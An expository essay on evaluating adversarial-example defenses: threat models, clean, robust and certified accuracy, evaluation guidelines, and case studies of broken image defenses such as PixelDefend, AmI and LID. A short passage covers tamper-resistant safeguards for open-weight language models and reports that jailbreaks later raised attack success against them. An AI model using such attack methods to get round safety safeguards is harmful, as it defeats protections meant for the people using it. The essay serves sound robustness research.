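# Threat models and reporting requirements for adversarial robustness claims

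## Adversarial examples and the published evaluation guidelines

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a machine learning model produce a wrong or forbidden output. In the usual example, an attacker changes a photograph's color values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a classifier that recognized the original gives the altered version a different label. Spam filters, malware detectors, ad blockers, voice assistants and language models have similar weaknesses. A defense is any change to a model or system meant to make such attacks fail. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) counts more than 200 papers on defenses written by 2018. Other researchers soon showed that most of the proposed defenses were weaker than claimed. Under guidelines published in 2018 and 2019, anyone who proposes a defense should state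 which attacks it is meant to withstand, publish code and trained models, and report accuracy both with and without an attack.

### A classifier, an attack and a defense

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, including dogs, trucks and airplanes, with a test set of 10,000 images. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10 that labels 95% of the test images correctly. This figure is the network's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs it classifies correctly. For a model with a defense, clean accuracy is measured with the defense switched on.

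An attacker who alters images must be limited in how much they can change. Without a limit, they could replace a photo of a dog with a photo of a truck, and the label "truck" would then be correct. The altered versions of an input that the attacker may submit make up the perturbation set. In most of the CIFAR-10 experiments by Athalye and colleagues, the attacker may raise or lower each color value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most 0.031, which is about eight of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The largest distance from the original input that the set allows is called the perturbation budget, usually written epsilon.

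Athalye, Carlini and Wagner give two definitions of an adversarial example in the slides of a talk on their paper. The first is an input crafted to fool a network, which they call correct but hard to formalize. The second is an input within distance epsilon of the original that the network gets wrong, which is easy to formalize but incomplete. Most published numbers for images are based on the second definition.

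Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the model correctly classifies every version in the perturbation set. If the model labels one permitted altered version of a dog photo "truck" and all the other versions "dog", the photo counts toward clean accuracy but not robust accuracy. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the perturbation set includes the unaltered photo.

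An attacker who knows the network uses its gradients to find that one version. The loss measures how wrong the network's output is, and its gradient gives the direction to shift each color value to raise the loss fastest. The attacker's program takes a small step in that direction, moves any value that has left the permitted range back to the edge, and repeats. Researchers call this projected gradient descent. Athalye and colleagues ran their attacks until the search settled, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps.

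PixelDefend, a defense from 2018, puts a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 images in front of the classifier. The model replaces each incoming image with a more probable one nearby, which is intended to remove the attacker's changes. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.031. It dismissed an attack on the whole system, partly because of the computation required and partly because the gradient nearly vanishes when it passes back through the many purifying steps. Athalye and colleagues got around this by running the purifier normally in the forward direction and substituting a simpler function when computing the gradient. Because a purifier returns nearly the image it received, the substitute can even be a function that returns its input unchanged. Their attack reduced accuracy to 9%.

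A drop in accuracy from 46% to 9% means 900 correct answers on 10,000 images instead of 4,600. Athalye and colleagues used a later generative model, PixelCNN++, because a trained copy was available, so they did not attack exactly the system that scored 46%. But the design was the same, and the better attack is the obvious explanation for the drop.

### Bounds from attacks and from proofs

Both figures for PixelDefend come from attacks, and an attack can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values. With a budget of eight levels up or down, each value has up to 17 settings, so the perturbation set of a single image can hold 17^3,072 versions. An attack can examine only a tiny fraction of them. Finding an adversarial example proves that the model is not robust on that image, but when an attack finds none, either none exists or the search was poor. The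 evaluation counts the image as robust in both of those cases, so accuracy under attack is equal to or higher than robust accuracy. The 9% is therefore also an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it further.

Combining several attacks image by image gives a tighter bound on robust accuracy than any one of them alone. For example, if a model classifies ten images correctly, and attack A fools it on images 1 to 5 and attack B on images 4 to 8, each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 50%. An attacker who can use both succeeds on eight images, so the accuracy to report is 20%.

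Proofs work from the other side. A verifier is a program that takes a network, an image and a perturbation set and tries to prove that no version in the set changes the label. One common approach tracks ranges: from the range of each color value the program computes a range for each unit in the first layer, then the next, up to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for "dog" exceeds the highest possible score for every other class, the label cannot change. The share of test images for which such a proof succeeds is certified accuracy. The ranges are usually wider than the values that can really occur, so the verifier may fail on an image that is in fact safe. *SoK* (2020), a survey of the field, calls such verification incomplete. With complete verification, a failed proof guarantees that an adversarial example exists, but the cost grows so fast that it does not scale to large networks.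 The three quantities stand in a fixed order:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

If a verifier proves 40 of 100 images safe and an attack succeeds on 45 others, robust accuracy lies between 40% and 55%. Whether the remaining 15 images are robust is unknown.

Better attacks and better verifiers both shrink that gap. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, formulated verification as an optimization problem that a solver can handle exactly. They measured error rather than accuracy, so an adversarial example raises their lower bound and a certificate reduces their upper one. They improved both bounds for every network they tested. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) applies the same kind of verifier to networks with provable robustness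 and compares the result with gradient attacks. Part of the gap came from stalled attacks. On CIFAR-10, the main cause was a loss so close to zero that the gradient gave no direction. Correcting for such failures changed accuracy under attack by 0.58 to 1.61 percentage points and, in one case, brought it within 0.46 points of the proven bound.

Researchers still rely on attacks partly because training a model for certification lowers its accuracy. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) reports that the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 from such training is typically half of what ordinary training achieves. The proof also covers only particular test images, while users care about images outside the test set. Some recent work reports certified and attack-based results together. For example, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*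 (2026) gives clean accuracy, certified accuracy, and accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Most defenses have no certificate, so the reliability of their published robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack used to measure it.

### Why researchers wrote guidelines

Researchers who tested their own defenses mostly attacked them too weakly. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that were claimed without proof to be robust against white-box attackers, who know the model and the defense in full. They broke six completely and one partly, while staying within the limits each paper had set for the attacker. Some of the original evaluations already contained evidence that their attacks were too weak. Thermometer encoding, a defense that turns each color value into a string of ones and zeros, kept 80% accuracy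 under its authors' white-box attack when combined with training on adversarial examples. But accuracy fell to 67% on examples the same authors had crafted on a different model. A white-box attacker could have used those examples too, so the white-box attack was clearly underperforming. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 30%. The problem was not unusual to 2018. In his 2019 keynote *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini went through defenses from machine learning and security conferences since 2016 and marked one after another as broken.

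### The advice of 2018

The first guideline text is the closing discussion of the February 2018 paper by Athalye and colleagues at MIT and Berkeley. They wrote for researchers designing future defenses and noted that much of their advice repeated earlier work. They wanted each defense to come with a realistic threat model, which states the conditions under which the defense should hold, and with claims specific enough to test. Their sample claim is 90% accuracy against an attacker who has full white-box access and can change each color value by up to 0.031. They also insisted on adaptive attacks, which are designed after the defense is complete and with knowledge of how it works.

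The paper won a best-paper award at ICML 2018, another leading conference. The award came with a second speaking slot, which Carlini used to discuss evaluation. The slides divide the subject into a precise threat model, a clear proposal of one specific defense with code and models, and a thorough evaluation. They describe the evaluator's job as trying, and failing, to show that the defense is wrong.

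Carlini turned the talk into a web page, dated 26 May 2018 and last updated that December, for people who run evaluations and for readers of defense papers who want to judge whether the evaluation was good enough. Nearly all of the page is about how to attack defenses. Carlini's first requirement is that researchers must actively try to defeat their defense after completing it. The page illustrates this with a toy cipher that rotates every letter by 13 places. The obvious attack rotates them back. Switching the cipher to 14 places stops that attack but adds no security, because the attacker will switch to 14 as well.

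Carlini therefore recommends at least 1,000 gradient steps to begin with, ten or more random starting points, and some gradient-free attacks in case the defense has only made the gradients useless. There is little advice on reporting. Carlini tells authors to judge a defense by the strongest attack on it and, when the attacker can distort the input without limit, to report how much distortion the attack needed, because an unlimited attacker should always succeed. A notice at the top of the page now describes the advice as out of date and refers readers to a longer paper.

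### *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*

That paper, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, appeared in February 2019. Its authors were Carlini, Nicolas Papernot, Ian Goodfellow and Alexey Kurakin of Google Brain, Anish Athalye, Dimitris Tsipras and Aleksander Mądry of MIT, and Wieland Brendel and Jonas Rauber of the University of Tübingen. Several of them had built defenses or attacks that the rest of the field used. They wrote for people who build defenses and for readers and reviewers who look for gaps in others' evaluations.

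The text opens with principles and reasons for studying attacks. The obvious reason is security. Another is that an attacker can uncover rare failures that random testing would miss. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. A third reason is to compare machines with people, who are seldom fooled by small changes to an image. The text then gives a checklist in three tiers, for common severe flaws, common pitfalls and special cases, followed by the rationale for each item.

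According to the published guidelines, a mistake on any item in the top tier of the list probably ruins the evaluation. Five of the nine items in that tier cover what a paper must specify or report. The others are the instruction to think while using the list, the demand for adaptive attacks, and checks that the attacks work properly. The right-hand column of the table applies the five reporting items to the PixelDefend example.

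| Item | What the authors ask for | For PixelDefend on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities; an attacker who knows how the defense works; a justification for any distance limit | The attacker wants any wrong label, knows classifier and purifier in full, and may move each color value by up to 0.031 |
| Code and models | Source code, trained models, an installation guide, and a one-line script that classifies an input | Both trained networks, and a command that sends one image through the two of them |
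| Clean accuracy | Accuracy without attack; for defenses that can refuse an input, a curve of the trade-off as the threshold for refusal changes | The share of the 10,000 unaltered images that the classifier labels correctly after purification |
| Success against budget | Attack success rate at rising budgets, until it reaches 100% | Results at 0.031 and at larger budgets, up to the point where accuracy is 0% |
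| Attacks | A description of the attacks, with all their settings | Number of gradient steps, step size, random starting points, and the function that stood in for the purifier |

The clean accuracy in the third row is a separate figure from the undefended classifier's 95%, and someone deciding whether to use the defense needs both. Carlini (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, makes accuracy the first condition in the definition of a defense. The last row requires attack settings because changing them can alter the same attack's success rate by an order of magnitude, so an attack's name alone gives a reader very little information. The guidelines recommend a short table of varied attacks, each tuned to the defense, over a long one of near-duplicates.

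"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" describes its checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation, and warns against following it mechanically or using it alone to decide whether an evaluation was adequate. Each item was included because it would have exposed the flaw in evaluations already known to be broken. Because the list is based on past mistakes, a useless defense could probably pass every item. Some of the strongest defenses of the day, meanwhile, did not meet all of them. The paper's example is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which trains a model to classify adversarial examples correctly. This was one of the two ICLR 2018 defenses whose claims survived the attacks by Athalye and colleagues, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget.

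The first half of that warning seems to apply more to the advice on attacks than to the reporting items. A test for misleading gradients may be irrelevant to a particular defense, but readers probably need the threat model and the clean accuracy for every defense. The second half applies to both. PixelDefend stated its dataset, distance measure and budget, yet the accuracy it reported under attack was 37 points higher than the accuracy that remained after the later attack. Those details did let others test the claim under the conditions it specified.

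The authors called the paper a living document. They put the source on GitHub, invited anyone to contribute, left the author list open, and dated the checklist 18 February 2019. They do not seem to have updated it for long. The changelog has two entries, one for the initial version and one for a note on author order two days later (it gives the year as 2018, evidently by mistake). The source text also contains later additions that the changelog omits. These are mostly advice on attacks, which is to run them from enough random starting points and to plot the loss as well as the success rate, since the loss can still be rising after the success rate has leveled off. The additions are undated, the bibliography contains nothing from after 2019, and the five reporting items have not changed.

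The 2019 guidelines anticipated that the flaws common at the time would give way to different ones, but this happened only in part. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented thirteen defenses whose developers had at least attempted adaptive attacks, so researchers were following that advice, though incompletely. But Carlini's *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving* reports that some defenses in 2020 still merely made gradient descent difficult, as at ICLR 2018, even though the papers presenting them argued at length that they had avoided this mistake. More recently, research on attacks has drawn similar criticism. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) objects that researchers often compare attacks on mismatched models, with unverified code and unequal computing budgets.

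## Why a robustness claim needs a threat model to be testable

The threat model is the first reporting item in the 2019 checklist. The other items depend on it, because nobody can measure accuracy under attack before deciding what counts as an attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense itself. Carlini and colleagues want one both from designers who worry about a real attacker and from researchers with no interest in security, such as those who compare machines with people. Their reason for including the second group applies to scientific claims in general.

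### The argument from falsifiability

A scientific claim has to be falsifiable, which means that some experiment could contradict it. For a robustness claim, that experiment is an attack, but a successful attack contradicts the claim only if the defense was supposed to withstand it. Carlini and colleagues list several things an unconstrained attacker could do, such as flipping bits in the network's stored weights or causing errors in the data processing. Nobody designs a defense against adversarial examples to stop these, so success with one of them is no evidence against such a defense. A robustness claim therefore needs a threat model to specify which attacks count against it. Without one, Carlini and colleagues write, defense proposals are often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable".

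The same robustness claim can be true or false, depending on who interprets it. Suppose an author publishes a classifier and says only "our model is robust to adversarial examples". A critic changes the color values of a dog photo by up to 0.031, and the classifier labels it "truck". The author replies that 0.031 is too large a change. The critic succeeds again at 0.02 and at 0.01, and the author gives the same reply each time. Because the author never stated a limit, no result can contradict the claim.

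Another critic submits a photo of a truck in place of the dog, gets the label "truck" and says the model is not robust. The author's claim doesn't rule out this swap, so the critic has refuted it. But every working classifier would fail the same test, so the result gives no information about the defense.

### What a testable claim contains

In their 2018 slides, Athalye and colleagues give an example of a good threat model, in which the defense is robust when the L2 distortion is less than 5 and the attacker has white-box knowledge. They pair it with a claim of 90% accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. L2 distortion is the straight-line distance between two images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each color value. A critic can test this claim by running an attack, measuring the distance and counting the errors, but can't test "our model is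 robust" this way.

A complete claim has five parts. The last column of the table fills them in for a hypothetical defense on CIFAR-10.

| Part | "Our model is robust" | The 2018 slide | A complete claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Missing | ImageNet | The 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images |
| Share of inputs | Missing | 90% | At least 90% |
| Perturbation set | Missing | L2 distance below 5 | Each color value, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves by at most 0.031 |
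| Attacker's knowledge | Missing | White-box | The network, its weights and the whole defense |
| Attacker's goal | Missing | Missing | Any wrong label |

The slide omits the attacker's goal and the scale of the color values. The definition of a threat model in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) also omits the goal, covering only what the attacker can know and do. On a scale from 0 to 1, an L2 distance of 5 is enough to shift every value in a 299-by-299 image by about two and a half brightness levels. On a scale from 0 to 255, the attacker could change at most 24 values, by one level each. Presumably the speaker meant the 0-to-1 scale, but the slide should state it so that critics don't have to guess.

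The complete claim allows 1,000 failures among the 10,000 images. It is false if someone can produce, for at least 1,001 of them, a permitted version that the model labels wrongly. Errors on unaltered images count, so if clean accuracy is 94%, the model already has 600 failures and the attacker has to find 401 more. The attacker can use any method, and anyone can check the result by measuring the distances and running the model.

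A single adversarial example does not refute a reported robust accuracy, which already permits individual failures, as Jung and Szyller (2026) point out in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*. A certificate covers one particular input, so a single counterexample disproves it.

Attackers who test only a sample of images must measure an accuracy further below the claimed one to refute the claim. Athalye and colleagues used 1,000 random images for the ImageNet defenses they attacked. If the true accuracy is 90%, a sample of that size has a standard error of almost one percentage point, so a measured 89% would not refute a claim of 90%. They measured 0% on two such defenses, which is too low for sampling error to explain.

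"90% accuracy under attack" is also ambiguous, which causes disputes. It can mean 90% against the attacks tested, or 90% against every attack that the threat model permits. Under the narrower meaning, the number is an experimental result, so a stronger attack does not contradict it, and only a failure to reproduce the experiment would. Athalye and colleagues want the broader meaning, which requires a defense to survive even attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they respect the threat model. Users of the defense need the broader meaning, so an author who intends only the narrower one should say so.

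The defense also has to be fully specified, down to every setting, which Athalye and colleagues consider a precondition for testing. It has to stay the same during the test, unlike the defense in Carlini (2024), *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, whose developers proposed a new component after learning of the break. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) raises the related question of how much an evaluation may credit to the defense. For instance, a filter around a language model should not get credit for requests that the model would have refused anyway.

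### Attacks inside and outside the claim

A precise claim also determines what an attack must show to refute it. If a defense is claimed to be robust up to an L2 distance of 1.5, Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack paper must show adversarial examples within that distance. Examples with an L-infinity distance below 0.1, meaning that every color value changes by less than 0.1, do not break the defense, because nobody claimed that it resists them. Carlini and colleagues still call such results important and useful, since they show that the defense may have limited use in practice.

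An L-infinity attack can test a claim of robustness within an L2 distance of 1.5, as long as the altered images stay within that distance. If the attack changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1, the L2 distance is about 5.5, far outside the claim. If it changes no value by more than 0.027, the L2 distance cannot exceed 1.5, and any misclassified image it produces is a valid counterexample.

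Athalye and colleagues followed this rule when they attacked the ICLR 2018 defenses. They note that exceeding the stated limits often makes it easy to find adversarial examples with invisible changes. Staying within the limits was harder, but it let them conclude that the original claims were incorrect. If they had used larger changes, every author could have replied that the attack was unfair. The rule is a small burden on the attacker when the claim is clear. Anyone can still test under other conditions and label the result accordingly. For example, Athalye and colleagues cite Sharma and Chen (2017) for the finding that training only on L-infinity examples gives limited robustness under other distance measures.

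Jung and Szyller's experiment is a more recent example of useful work outside a claim. They picked CIFAR-10 training photos that seemed to lie close to the boundary between two classes, gave them the wrong label, and trained defended networks on the altered data. Then they searched for a permitted change to each photo that would restore the original label. With 1% of the training photos relabeled and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues as the defense, they succeeded on 91% of the photos whose wrong label the network had learned. An ordinary attack at the same budget succeeded on 37% of ordinary photos. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Jung and Szyller chose photos that looked easy to attack and pushed them back toward their true class. Robust accuracy on the test set hardly changed, so a claim about a share of test images still holds, but the experiment shows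 that such a claim gives little information about the most vulnerable inputs.

### Unwritten conventions

For a standard defense on a standard dataset, there is some force to the objection that stating the threat model is pedantic. Researchers who work on CIFAR-10 mostly use the same budget and assume a white-box attacker who wants any wrong label, so colleagues understand "our model is robust" as shorthand. The word "often" in the remark about falsifiability allows for such cases.

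It failed for AmI, a detector of adversarial examples for face recognition. *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018) presented AmI at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and was among the top 3% of submissions. AmI identifies the neurons that respond to features people recognize, such as eyes and noses, and builds a second copy of the network in which those neurons count for more. When the two networks disagree about a face, AmI rejects the image.

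Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, found that the AmI paper contained no threat model and no specific claim about robustness. The AmI authors told Carlini privately that they had meant to limit changes to the input to 0.01, a third of the limit used in almost all earlier work, but their paper doesn't give this number. A critic who used the usual limit would have allowed changes three times as large as the authors intended, and they could have dismissed the result.

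Carlini attacked AmI with perturbations of size 0.01. He crafted an image that fooled the original network with high confidence, checked whether AmI's second network made the same mistake, and if it didn't, started again with another target label. The attack always succeeded eventually, after a median of 25 attempts. AmI detected none of the final images, although it rejected 9.9% of harmless ones. Carlini describes this attacker as oblivious to the defense. The attacker does make each image without using the defense, but needs the defended system's responses to know which images to discard. A threat model that calls an attacker oblivious should therefore specify whether the attacker can query the defended system.

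Six years later, it was still unclear how well AmI worked. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025) traced much of the confusion to beta, a setting that affects how much the second network strengthens the chosen neurons and that the AmI paper never defines. At the default beta of 60, AmI caught 19% of the examples from one attack, for which the AmI paper reports 97%. Ma and Ye reproduced the 97% exactly with a beta of 8. Other attacks needed different values, up to 19, so a defender would have to know which attack was coming to choose the right beta.

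Ma and Ye also reran Carlini's attack. At the default setting, three images fooled both networks in the same way and escaped detection. With beta at 5, AmI caught all three, which Ma and Ye report as a detection rate of 100%, but it also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 images that had not fooled the original network. A detector that flags almost every image would be expected to catch those three, so the retuned result does not support the claim.

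Conventions also differ between groups. Athalye and colleagues complain that researchers use "white-box", "grey-box", "black-box" and "no-box" for slightly different assumptions, often with several meanings for the same word. They also had to report the size of one attack on ImageNet twice, as 0.05 by their own version of the L2 distance and as 0.01 by the defense paper's version. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of methods that protect pictures by adding adversarial changes to them, describes five research communities with "mutually incompatible vocabularies". In that field, white-box access makes a result less impressive because the protector could inspect the system that will process the picture, whereas an ordinary defense faces its hardest test when the attacker has white-box access.

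### Exploratory work and the dispute over LID

Stating a provisional threat model takes little effort, even in exploratory research, where some object that the requirement comes too early. Someone who measures a property of adversarial examples is not promising to protect anyone, and may not yet know which attackers matter. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) nonetheless describes clearly stated threat models as imperfect but useful stepping stones for later research, and recommends defining what they do not cover. For exploratory work, one sentence giving the provisional threat model and its limits may be enough.

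Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, studied local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which roughly measures how fast the number of neighboring data points grows with distance from a given point. They found that LID was higher for adversarial examples than for normal ones, especially in the deeper layers of a network. They trained a simple detector on LID, and it generally did better than several existing detectors against five attacks on three datasets.

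Athalye and colleagues examined nine ICLR 2018 defenses, including LID, and found that LID missed adversarial examples crafted to fool the classifier with high confidence, even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. They report that accuracy falls to 5% at the usual perturbation budget. LID's developers told them privately that the detector "is not intended as a defense". Athalye and colleagues included this statement but noted that the developers had still presented LID as "a robust method for detecting adversarial examples that is not easy to evade", by trying their own adaptive attack and showing that it failed.

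Ma and colleagues write that the main goal is to characterize adversarial examples, "instead of being applied as a pure defense method". This wording is from the March 2018 version, a month after the attack paper first appeared, so it may be partly a response to the criticism. In that version, they also describe the detector as robust only to the "normal low confidence" form of one strong attack, and leave variations in confidence to future work. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, likewise describe LID as a proposal for studying adversarial examples.

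The high-confidence attack refutes the LID paper if the paper claims that its detector is hard to evade, but not if it only reports how the detector did against five attacks at their default settings. The abstract encourages the first interpretation by advertising gains over other detectors "by large margins". One early sentence excluding high-confidence attacks would probably have prevented the disagreement, which also affects the well-known count by Athalye and colleagues of six defenses completely broken out of nine. They acknowledge that LID was not proposed as a defense "per se", and without it the count becomes five out of eight.

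### Precise claims of little value

A claim can have all five parts and still be worthless if the assumed attacker is too weak. Any model keeps its clean accuracy against an attacker who may not change anything. Some papers have made claims nearly this weak by assuming an attacker who is unaware of the defense. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying such an attacker. Carlini and Wagner made the same assumption in 2017, but only to show that some defenses failed even under it. They later regretted not making this explicit and asked others to stop citing their paper in support of the assumption. Athalye and colleagues similarly object to artificial limits on the attacker's computing power. A defense that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

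A true claim can also be weak. Besides the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one other ICLR 2018 defense survived the attacks by Athalye and colleagues. Its developers had tested it properly with a strong attack and claimed only 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, where the method of Mądry and colleagues keeps more than 70%.

This objection is correct, and it limits what the argument from falsifiability can establish. A threat model makes a claim falsifiable, but the claim's value depends on which attackers it leaves out. Carlini and colleagues address this separately by asking that a defense built for security assume a realistic attacker. A written threat model at least lets readers see and judge the exclusions, though authors may hesitate to advertise them if reviewers prefer sweeping claims.

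Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, state their threat model openly. They want to keep people who download a language model from training its safeguards away. Their attacker can change the model's weights freely with a reasonable amount of computing, such as 500 training steps. They exclude attackers who would spend a significant fraction of the cost of the original training, for the good reason that such attackers could train a model without safeguards themselves. They also exclude jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its rules, but in the threat model they give no reason for this beyond the paper's focus. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, later used jailbreaks and similar methods against safeguards of this type and raised attack success rates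 from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

A successful jailbreak does not contradict a claim that covers only resistance to further training. But the exclusion of jailbreaks matters a great deal to a developer deciding whether to release a model, who cares about harmful use by any route. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, still advise researchers to "carefully cabin claims" to well-defined and rigorously examined threat models, because such claims can give the people who rely on them a candid assessment. This seems right, provided that the exclusions are stated wherever the claim is, including in the abstract.

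Claims about small changes to images raise the same problem. In a 2019 exchange, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer urged researchers to broaden what they mean by robustness, and *Discussion and Author Responses* agreed that a wider notion will become increasingly important. Carlini and colleagues also call threat models based on small distances "highly limited". They still defend these threat models, because a model that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings, even though success under small changes guarantees nothing there. This argument is convincing when the real attacker has more freedom than the threat model allows, but less so when the attacker has less. For example, an attacker who must fool a camera with a sticker on a road sign cannot set each color value in the image separately, and might fail against a model that a white-box attacker defeats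 easily.

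## Stating the attacker's goals and knowledge

In a threat model, the attacker's goal determines which outputs count as a successful attack, and the attacker's knowledge determines which methods are allowed. Two researchers can report different results for the same model, images and perturbation budget if they assume different goals or knowledge.

### Untargeted, targeted and one-sided goals

In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts as a success, so "truck" and "cat" are equally good for a photo of a dog. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses one wrong label in advance and succeeds only if the model gives that label. A source-to-target attack also fixes the class of the original input. For example, an attacker may want only stop signs to pass for speed limit signs. Carlini and colleagues treat "source-target" and "targeted" as two names for one goal, but a paper that reports a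 success rate should still specify which source classes it covers, because the rate for stop signs may be very different from the average over all signs.

Terms for the attacker's goals vary between papers. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first ten years, calls untargeted attacks "error-generic" and targeted attacks "error-specific". *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) uses "targeted" for an attack that focuses on one input or a small set of inputs. An attacker who wants one specific photo misclassified as any wrong class is therefore carrying out a targeted attack by the 2006 definition but an untargeted attack by the current one.

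Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so an attacker who accepts any wrong label succeeds at least as often as one who needs a specific label. The gap can be large. Suppose the permitted changes to a CIFAR-10 image can produce three of its nine possible wrong labels. An untargeted attack can succeed on this image, but a targeted attack has only one chance in three if the evaluator picks the target label at random. If every test image were like this, the model's robust accuracy would be 0%. A targeted evaluation would report an attack success rate of 33%, and a reader might conclude that the model resists two attacks out of three.

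A malware detector has only two labels, so each file has one wrong label and targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. A threat model should instead state which direction of error counts. Carlini and colleagues note that defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign, since someone who writes malware usually gains nothing when the detector flags a harmless program. Suppose a detector correctly labels 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, and an attacker can disguise 200 of the malicious files as benign and alter 300 of the harmless ones so that the detector flags them. If both kinds of error count, accuracy under attack is 50%. If only evasion counts, the detector catches 300 of 500 malicious files, or 60%.

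Some attackers want false alarms. Barreno and colleagues distinguish an integrity attack, which gets intrusions past a detector, from an availability attack, which causes so many missed intrusions and false alarms that the system becomes unusable. In their example, an attacker corrupts the training data of a network intrusion detector until it blocks legitimate connections and the administrator switches it off. The one-sided count is therefore right for a claim about evasion, but it can't support a claim that the detector will stay usable under attack.

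### The goal in the evaluation of adversarial logit pairing

In 2018, Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow proposed adversarial logit pairing, a defense that trains a network to produce similar scores for an image and for an adversarial version of it. They tested it on ImageNet against white-box attackers who could change each color value by up to 16 of 255 levels, about twice the usual limit on CIFAR-10. The attackers had to make the network output a specific wrong label, chosen at random. Under these conditions, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy, compared with 1.5% for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

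Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the developers' released model. Using the developers' own evaluation code, they found that accuracy dropped significantly when they raised the number of gradient steps from 20 to 100. They then wrote their own version of the attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. When the target label was chosen at random, the attack produced it on 98.6% of the images. The model labeled 0.6% correctly and gave another wrong label on the remaining 0.8%. When any wrong label counted as a success for the attack, the model's accuracy was 0.1%.

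An author could therefore report three different figures for the robustness of this one model at this one budget:

| Attacker's goal | What the author counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen label | Images on which the model does not give the chosen label | 1.4% |
| A chosen label | Images that the model labels correctly | 0.6% |
| Any wrong label | Images that the model labels correctly | 0.1% |

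The differences are small here because the model had almost no robustness left to measure. The goal also explains little of the fall from 27.9%, which is probably mostly due to the longer attack, though the developers told Engstrom and colleagues that their results came from other, unreleased models. The choice of goal could matter much more on a model with some robustness.

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow used targeted attacks because Athalye and colleagues had recommended them for ImageNet. Many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are similar breeds of dog, and an attacker gains little by getting one breed mistaken for another. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the advice was for people who evaluate attacks and does not extend to training a defense or showing that one is secure. A targeted attack has a harder goal, so its success is stronger evidence of weakness, but resistance to targeted attacks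 alone is weaker evidence of robustness. This seems right, so researchers who defend a model should normally let the attacker have the easier goal of causing any misclassification.

### Existing errors and rejected inputs

It is easy to leave out of a paper whether the model must classify an input correctly before the attack. Carlini and colleagues mention in a footnote that many papers require this, while others accept any altered input that the model classifies differently from the original.

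Suppose a model labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly. An untargeted attack makes it mislabel 600 of those 800, and also changes the label of 100 of the 200 images that the model already had wrong. An author could calculate the attack success rate in three ways:

- 600 of 800, or 75%, if only images that the model first classified correctly count
- 800 of 1,000, or 80%, if existing errors count as successes
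- 700 of 1,000, or 70%, if any change of label counts

The last method counts an attack as a success even when it corrects the model, for example by changing the label on an image of a dog from "cat" to "dog". Accuracy under attack avoids this problem. It is 20% here, because the model still labels 200 of the 1,000 images correctly. An author who prefers to report a success rate has to state which images are in the denominator.

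The other detail is how to count inputs that the defense refuses. Most papers on detectors count a refusal as a failure for the attacker. In *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022), for instance, an attacker who knows the defense succeeds only by evading both the classifier and the detector with the same input. This is reasonable when the attacker has a single attempt, but many attackers can try again after a refusal.

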